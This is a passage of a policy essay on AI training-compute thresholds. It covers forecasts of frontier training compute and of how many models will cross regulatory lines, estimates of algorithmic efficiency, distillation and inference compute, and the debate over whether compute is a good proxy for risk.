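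OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's parameter count, so outsiders cannot calculate its training compute from the architecture. The best evidence is about the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing its training as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number and said the chips were from the Blackwell generation.

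A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times as many as an H100. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform

100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 10^20 FLOP/s

or 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The cluster would pass Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 in about a week, and would pass ten times GPT-4's compute in 24 days. Frontier runs usually last much longer than that, so the prediction has probably come true. It isn't certain, because neither executive said how long the run lasted or whether all the chips worked on it throughout.

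Astra could have used several times GPT-4.5's compute and still be well below the fivefold trend. Extrapolating that trend from Grok 4 gives about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2026. The same 100,000 chips would need about a year to reach that total in 16-bit arithmetic, or six months if OpenAI used the faster 8-bit format at the same utilisation. A 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic would total 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter of the trend value.

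### Three years ahead

The choice of growth rate matters more the further ahead a forecast looks, because the difference compounds. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025:

| Growth per year | Largest run in 2028 | When the trend reaches 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 6.3 × 10^28 | Mid-2027 |
| 3x | 1.4 × 10^28 | Early 2028 |
| 2x | 4 × 10^27 | Late 2029 |

The highest figure for 2028 is 16 times the lowest. An error in the starting point matters less because it changes every forecast by the same factor, regardless of how far ahead it is. If training Grok 4 actually took 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, every figure in the middle column would triple.

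One reason to take the lower rates seriously is that part of the past growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods become available before they finish. On the current trend, developers will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training time then stays constant and nothing else changes, annual growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold. Developers could compensate by buying chips faster.

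The supply of chips sets another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown, so their share of it has risen. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of the total that they can grow only about as fast as chip production. Training runs could still grow faster if developers moved chips to them from inference or experiments, but only until there were no more chips to move.

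*AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI, concludes that training compute can keep growing until the end of the decade. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. The most credible reasons it gives for growth to depart from this projection are a loss of confidence among investors, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how developers make AI, such as automating much of the research.

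### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

A regulator also needs to know how many models its rule will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made the first detailed forecast. They used counts from 2017 to 2023 from Epoch's database of notable models. For each year up to 2028, they projected how releases would be spread across levels of training compute and counted the models above each threshold. They repeated this under many combinations of assumptions to get a range for each count.

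One forecast puts the number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 FLOP at between 45 and 148, both as 90% intervals. More models cross the threshold each year than the year before. As the largest training runs move further above a fixed threshold, ordinary models begin to exceed it too.

The number of new models above a compute threshold is steadier if the threshold moves with the frontier. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The level is less certain than the steadiness, because Epoch, using the same database, projects growth of 11% a year to 11 such models in 2030, which implies only six or seven in 2025.

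That projection comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month after Kumar and Manning's paper. Epoch first forecasts the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then estimates how compute is distributed among the year's smaller models, using the pattern seen since 2010 and adjusting for how many developers stay close to the frontier. Finally, it samples models from that distribution and counts those above each threshold.

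In the median of three scenarios, investment in the largest cluster grows about threefold a year to $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative scenario, it levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the frontier. In the aggressive scenario, it reaches $1 trillion. Epoch first used $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one, but lowered both figures because the resulting training runs would have needed implausible amounts of electricity.

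| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch's median forecast is 80 models at the start of 2028. Interpolating between that and the 2030 figure gives roughly 140 to 160 at the end of 2028, around the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. The two forecasts predict increases of similar scale, but they use the same dataset, so a flaw in it would affect both.

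The number of models above a compute threshold depends on what counts as a model. Epoch counts new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by further training V3, as one model. A law that treated each released version as a separate model would cover more. The later counts are probably too low because data on smaller models is scarce. This shortage was already visible at 10^23 FLOP. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed that figure, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate.

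To test its approach, Epoch fitted a simpler version to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would pass various thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, or by 8.5 when the data ended in 2019. Errors of that size matter much more to an agency expecting ten models than to one expecting 200.

### The forecasts against the evidence of late 2026

Epoch's public list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025 with 33 entries, which had appeared at about 14 a year since GPT-4. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, though Epoch couldn't rule them out. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2028 runs from 103 to 306 models. Developers would have to release about 20 a year to reach 103, a modest increase, and nearly 80 a year to reach 306. The lower half of the interval therefore looks well within reach, but the upper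 end would require a large acceleration, for which there is no public evidence yet.

The number of models above 10^26 is harder to check. In Epoch's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that figure, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a plausible range reaching down to 5 × 10^25. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three. Eight other models on the list have no numerical estimate. If all eight were above 10^26, the total would be 11, close to the ten that Epoch's median scenario gave for the start of 2026. If none were, the forecast was more than three times too high, unless developers released several such models in the second half of 2025.

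The median forecast for the start of 2027 is 30, but the limited evidence released since then suggests a lower number. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP rules out some of the obvious candidates. GPT-6 Astra's hardware also cost less than the median scenario assumes. Its 100,000 Blackwell chips cost about $4 billion at $3 million per 72-chip server, the price Epoch used. The scenario starts at $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and grows threefold a year, reaching about $12 billion by the spring of 2026. Another company may have used a larger cluster, and Huang said that 400,000 chips were to follow, which would cost about $17 billion at the same price. On present evidence, though, a figure between the conservative and median scenarios seems more likely than one above the median.

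### Planning with a forecast this uncertain

Even so, a legislature can rely on the direction and rough size of the change. In all three of Epoch's scenarios, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at least doubles between 2027 and 2030. If one team of evaluators needs two months per model, the regulator would need an average of about three teams from 2027 to 2029 in the conservative scenario, 11 in the median and 25 in the aggressive. The legislature could sensibly fund three teams and include in the law a way to add more, or to raise the threshold, once the regulator has its own count of models. None of the scenarios accounts for firms shrinking their training runs to stay below the threshold, which would reduce the number of models to evaluate without necessarily reducing the danger.

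The date of the first training run of a given size is much less predictable. Epoch's scenarios put the first model above 10^28 FLOP in 2027, 2028 or 2029, and a single company's decisions can affect the date more than the trend does. A duty that has to be in force before the first run of a given size should therefore take effect well before the median projected date. Alternatively, the law could apply the duty once a developer gives notice that it plans such a run.

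A compute forecast is also not a forecast of what the models will be able to do. In early 2025, an analyst who expected OpenAI's next major advance to come from a larger training run than GPT-4.5's would have been surprised by GPT-5.

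## Allowing for capability that the compute count misses

In January 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released the previous July, is 86 times as high, yet the two models have nearly the same score on Epoch's index of general capability. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, but even if it were 30 times too high, Grok 4 would still have used almost three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

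Models with equal training compute can differ in ability because of better algorithms and data, post-training, distillation, or extra compute spent on inference.

### A common scale for ability

Comparing ability across several years is difficult because no single benchmark works for long. Early models score near zero on a hard test, and later models score near 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models:

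expected score = σ(slope × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, so the fit can place all of them on one scale, even pairs with no benchmark in common. Epoch AI publishes the rescaled capability scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The fit doesn't use compute data, so comparing ECI scores with compute isn't circular unless the compute estimate itself came from benchmark scores.

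| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Epoch's uncertainty ranges for these scores are several points wide, so the order of the last four models means little. Their scores differ from GPT-4's by much more than the error. Two of them score about 20 points higher than GPT-4 and used less than a third of its training compute.

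A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than expected from their overall capability.

The same data suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year (about 8 ECI points) before April 2024 and by 0.69 (about 16 points) afterwards. The evidence for a break is moderate, because the increase is just under the twofold change they had set as their test for an acceleration, and the test gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found a similar change in its own data, where the doubling time for task length fell from seven months to four.

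While the measured ability of the best models was rising about twice as fast as before, their training compute did not speed up in the same way and mostly stayed below three times GPT-4's total. Someone who followed only their compute would have concluded that progress was slowing down.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying a run's actual compute by this factor gives its "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed to reach the same performance.

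The best-known estimate, threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper led by Anson Ho. It covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and fits a scaling law that includes the calendar year:

loss = E + (A / N^p) × e^(−r·t) + (B / D^q) × e^(−s·t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, t is the number of years since a reference date, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results. As t increases, the two middle terms shrink, as they would if the model and its dataset had grown. The rates r and s therefore measure how quickly methods have improved. With updated data, the 95% interval for the threefold figure runs from 1.5 to 64.

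*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the capability scale instead of loss:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b rises as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three Meta Llama families, since models in a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models that did not rely on distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Most of the uncertainty in that factor comes from k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of four, using only the Llama 3.1 models gives twenty, and the full range is 1 to 50.

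The formula also gives a rough split of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 between added compute and better methods. Capability rose by 1.05 units while estimated compute roughly tripled. The extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 3.1, or 0.19 units. The other 0.86 requires a 165-fold gain in efficiency over 2.4 years, or about eightfold a year. If GPT-5 really took three times as much compute as Epoch estimates, the gain drops to about fivefold a year. Either way, better methods explain more of the difference than a larger training run, assuming that k for the Llama models also holds for GPT-5.

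MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis sets a series of capability levels and, for each one, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate at which the compute requirement fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16-fold a year. An average that uses the author's subjective weights is 60-fold, which halves the requirement every two months. The author's forecast for the following year was lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

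### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in compute needed to match an existing ability. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the outputs of better models. MIRI's figure includes those savings along with post-training, while the threefold estimate covers only pre-training. Catch-up figures may also be too high because newer developers tune their models to familiar benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time.

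The datasets are also small. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times. The comparison is weak evidence about progress because Grok 4 may have been an inefficient model. Unusual models can also distort trend lines fitted to a handful of record holders, though less severely.

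Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the test used. An earlier study by Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. A harder target would have made algorithms look responsible for nearly all of the gain.

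Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a statistical problem in the threefold estimate. The fit assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. But a laboratory may train a larger model because its methods are unusually good, and the fit then can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the compute. The resulting bias could make the estimate too high or too low. Ho, whose estimate this is, calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

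Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year for all training including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says the guess might change from day to day. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model also from OpenAI. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That improvement works out at two- to fivefold a year.

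### Better data, and gains that depend on scale

An efficiency gain of tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with the visible changes in the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some methods save more compute in larger runs.

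In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared how much compute newer datasets and newer training recipes save. They chose a representative public recipe and dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

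With both changes together, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold implied by multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is well below threefold a year. Their models were too small to benefit from some innovations, and they left out synthetic data and improvements in how text is split into tokens. They also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a comparison of small runs can't show.

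Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of scale directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the finding that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce that gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much efficiency was lost. All the innovations they tested accounted for a combined gain of less than 10 times. Adding estimates from other studies still left the total below 100 times.

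They then compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Efficiency improved eightfold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. This happens when one scaling curve is steeper than the other. If loss above the floor falls as C^(−b₁) with the old method and as C^(−b₂) with the new one, then

efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

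If b₁ were 70% of b₂, for example, the new method's advantage would double with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, about 88% of that gain comes from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Measured efficiency could therefore keep rising for years after an invention as developers use it to train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new.

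The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

These results come from small experiments, using Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and are extrapolated over several factors of ten in compute. They also conflict with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which allowed the scaling exponents to change over time and found the effect negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large runs as settled. It describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. A cap on training compute would then also limit what new algorithms could achieve. If efficiency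 instead multiplies compute, progress under a cap would continue at the full rate at which methods improve.

### How far a threshold drifts in two years

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance after t years is

compute needed = compute today / g^t

The table shows what this means for a performance level that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Annual gain | Source of the rate | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
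|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | Dwarkesh Podcast, small public models | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5 years |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a model trained two years from now to match today's 10^26 FLOP models would still be just above the EU threshold. At sixfold a year, it would be well below. At 60-fold, it would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP criterion that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

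A legislature that wants to know how soon smaller developers will match today's best models should use a catch-up rate, because those developers can distil and copy. A forecast of the frontier itself needs a rate that excludes the compute saved by distilling and copying, since nobody can copy an ability that doesn't exist yet. Given the weaknesses in the data, I would not base a plan on any single row.

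Most of the central estimates fall between threefold and 16-fold a year, and over two years the high end compounds to 28 times the low end. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, an efficiency gain measured in runs of 10^26 FLOP may be smaller in runs of 10^24. The drift would then slow as the requirement falls.

### Wider access and the lead of large developers

Falling requirements might seem to make a compute threshold useless within a few years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that this overlooks what large developers do with the same improvements. Their model combines cheaper hardware with better algorithms:

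performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Large developers benefit from the performance effect as much as small ones, so they tend to stay ahead and find new capabilities first.

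Suppose one developer can use 10^25 FLOP and another 10^27, and efficiency improves sixfold a year for both. The smaller developer matches the larger one's current performance after about 2.6 years. By then the larger developer's efficiency has also improved a hundredfold, so it still has 100 times as much effective compute as the smaller one.

Pilz and colleagues name conditions that would change this result. Leaders can widen the gap by investing more or by keeping their best methods secret. The gap narrows if performance approaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits. Releasing a model's parameters also narrows the gap, because others can then use the model without paying to train it.

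Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap is 8 ECI points. Closed developers have therefore kept their lead, as Pilz and colleagues would expect, though this comparison is only a partial test.

But the lag is shorter than their model predicts from compute alone. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. If both developers had equally good methods and efficiency improved sixfold a year, a gap of that size would take 16 months to close. If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, it would take 10 or 11 months. Open-weight developers may have learned from closed models' outputs or found better methods of their own, and the estimate for GPT-5 may be too high.

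The four-month figure may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber capabilities in October 2026. The newsletter Interconnects notes that such comparisons use simple, standard test setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

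GPT-5 also scored slightly above Grok 4 with about an eighth of the estimated compute. OpenAI is a very large buyer of compute, but GPT-5 was not an especially large training run. Pilz and colleagues' argument is about investors in compute, so it supports close oversight of the biggest developers more strongly than it supports a threshold on the size of each run.

### Post-training and distillation

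Epoch AI cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times would. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year for post-training progress, but has not explained the figure.

Developers publish so little about reinforcement learning compute that Ho could not find a reliable growth trend. DeepSeek's models give a few data points. Epoch estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. If both estimates count compute the same way, the later training added about a fifth to V3's compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, used only 5% more compute than R1 and scored four ECI points higher. At the average k from the Llama models, a developer would otherwise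 have to triple its compute to gain four points. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

In reinforcement learning, too, the benefit of better algorithms may depend on scale. Ho cites 2025 work by Khatri and colleagues in which better algorithms made the training curves steeper, so their advantage grew as the run continued.

When a model is distilled from a larger one, the compute count for its own training omits most of the computation behind its abilities. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT language model with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. An analyst who counts only DistilBERT's training run would record a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But someone had to train BERT first, and the two runs together took more compute than BERT alone.

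Distillation therefore helps developers catch up with the frontier much more than it helps them advance it. Ho explains that if the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distilling it can reproduce its ability with much less compute but won't produce the ability of a model ten times larger. The distinction is less clear when a company distils from its own unreleased model, because the distilled model may then be the most capable one the public has seen. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

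### Inference compute

Repeated attempts can raise a model's chance of solving a problem without further training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Someone has to recognise the correct answer, so repeated attempts work best for tasks where a machine can check the result, such as mathematical proofs or computer programs. They don't help if the model can never solve the problem.

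The roughly tenfold saving from reasoning methods is partly an exchange of training compute for inference compute, since Gundlach and colleagues note that it comes with substantially higher inference costs. The net saving depends on how much the model is used. Suppose a developer trains with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, and makes up the difference by having a model with 100 billion active parameters generate 50,000 extra tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter and token, each answer uses an extra 10^16 FLOP, so the 9 × 10^25 FLOP saved in training would cover nine billion answers. A service that gives 300 million such answers a day would use up the saving in a month, while a research group with a few thousand hard problems would use very little of it.

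These examples don't give a general rate for converting inference compute into equivalent training compute, because the benefit of longer reasoning varies by task. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length, but this hundredfold reduction is an unmeasured illustration. Epoch's ECI table can't show what extra inference adds either, because it lists the same score, 158, for GPT-5.5 at its low and extra-high reasoning settings.

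Ansari finds that neither the EU threshold nor the former US one attaches duties to inference. Extending them to inference would be difficult because a large training run is one long job by an identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. In the example above, 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens would take 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. A limit low enough to catch those attempts would also catch a great deal of ordinary use, and whether a model exceeded a limit on its total inference would depend mostly on its popularity.

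Responsibility is also divided. One company may train a model, another may run it, a third may build it into a product that can use other software, and the user decides what to ask. Each sees only part of the computation. Inspecting individual requests would raise more serious privacy problems than inspecting a training run, because it would reveal what people ask. When people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no cloud provider sees the requests.

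*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. For fifteen of them, a major provider already uses the necessary technology commercially, though not necessarily to the standard a regulator would need. The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that users have limited skills. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven and agreed on five. Ansari would keep using training compute to identify models worth examining, and would add separate rules for how companies deploy them.

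## Judging what scale says about danger

A legislature that imposes safety duties above a compute threshold relies on three inferences, each supported by less evidence than the one before. The first is that a model trained with that much compute performs well on average. The second is that a model that performs well on average has some specific dangerous ability, and the third is that a model with that ability is likely to cause serious harm.

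### From compute to performance, ability and harm

Researchers have the most evidence for the link between compute and average performance. Loss falls smoothly as training runs grow, and models from one family improve with size. The link is weaker across models from different developers or years because their methods differ. Extra inference compute weakens it further because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, it can raise a model trained below a compute threshold to the level of one trained above it.

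Average performance is a weaker guide to any particular ability. Scaling laws predict loss, and attempts to predict scores on specific tasks have had mixed results, according to Hooker's research review, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Code generation has improved along a fairly predictable curve while compute grew by a factor of ten billion. Many other abilities improve irregularly, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. Larger models did worse on a few tasks, though according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, scores on some of these tasks began to rise again with further scaling.

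Some sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score a test. If only an exactly right answer earns credit, a model that has been getting steadily closer appears to improve all at once. Such a jump can still matter to a regulator, because a cyberattack that almost works may do no damage.

Whether an ability leads to harm depends largely on things outside the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* points to the number and skill of malicious users, how well society copes with attacks, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to criminals and to the engineers who fix them. Safety training matters too, and Hooker points out that a threshold treats two models with the same training compute as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

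Hooker reports that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data. But these harms also appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so they can't explain why a legislature would choose that figure. Nobody can measure how catastrophic harm changes with scale, because there have been no AI catastrophes. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere policy paper based on Hooker's essay, contrasts this with birth weight. Doctors use a weight threshold to identify infants at risk, and they have clear evidence linking weight to risk.

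An invented example shows how much is lost along the way. Suppose the correlation at each of the three steps is 0.8, and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and harm is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

If compute, ability and harm all follow bell curves, a regulator that examines the 20 models with the most compute out of 100 will catch about three of the five most dangerous ones on average. Picking 20 models at random would catch one. If the correlation between ability and harm is only 0.5, the correlation between compute and harm falls to 0.32, and the regulator catches about two. Selecting models by compute could therefore catch two or three times as many of the most dangerous models as selecting at random, even if compute is a poor measure of danger.

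### Hooker's critique and the defenders' reply

Sara Hooker wrote her essay as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. She concludes that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main reason is that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

Much of her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. In about two years, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77%. Small models also began to beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

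These comparisons use parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers reported 3.5 trillion for their model. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, so Falcon used about five times as much compute with 22 times as many parameters. The example still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly.

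Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. When she wrote, no deployed model was known to meet the US threshold of 10^26, and she worried that regulators with few technical staff would prepare for hypothetical future models and neglect the harms of existing ones. That concern is weaker now that developers have trained models above 10^26. Her argument about small models has become stronger, because Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's capability index with about a hundredth of the estimated compute.

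She would keep compute but combine it with other measures in an index of risk, including benchmarks for the particular dangers a government has said it is worried about. She also wants governments to define the compute count properly.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, which defends thresholds, accepts much of this criticism. It calls compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, citing Hooker. It disagrees mainly about what a threshold is for. If a threshold only decides which models to examine, the paper argues, it should be compared with the other measures available at that stage. Capability tests come too late, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. Forecasts of a model's abilities exist, but forecasters disagree so much that they are probably unreliable.

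Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could make its model do badly on a known benchmark without making it less capable. If the developer uses less compute with the same training methods, the model will be less capable.

Another argument for compute thresholds is that they spare small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a threshold that rises slowly over time would limit testing to a handful of large developers, whereas the critics' alternatives would burden startups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports thresholds, calling them "often imperfect but necessary". It advises policymakers to decide first what a policy should achieve, and to keep the option of replacing the metric as well as the threshold's value.

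I find the defenders' reply convincing for a duty to notify or to test. Hooker's index has the timing problem they describe, because its benchmarks need a finished model. But the filter still misses some dangerous models, even if it is better than the alternatives, and it can get worse faster than its defenders expected. *Training Compute Thresholds* predicted in 2024 that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual, and that post-training was unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Within months, developers had found the reasoning methods that, by Epoch AI's estimate, reduce the pre-training needed roughly tenfold.

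### Biological models and the 10^23 line

Specialised biological models such as AlphaFold 2 use much less compute than general ones, so the 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences.

xTrimoPGLM, a language model for proteins, exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six, according to Hooker. Its total of about 6 × 10^23 operations is still only 6% of the EU's threshold for general models. At the optimistic chip rent that *Training Compute Thresholds* assumes, $1.80 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $420,000, which is within reach of many companies and universities.

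Hooker writes that several models had passed the biological threshold by mid-2024 and that many more were within a factor of ten of it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which cites the same survey of biological models, counts only one above it. Hooker adds that the models above the threshold don't seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones, so the threshold may be too low. Her essay gives no test results for this. Even if she is right, the order required only reports, which can be a worthwhile precaution before anyone has evidence of a jump in risk.

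The word "primarily" created a larger problem. Hooker points out that a developer could keep biological data below half of the training set so that the general threshold applied to its model instead. She names Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b as models that can work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as biological. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and used 40% of them on biological sequences. The biological part would be 360 times the lower threshold, but the developer would not have had to report the model.

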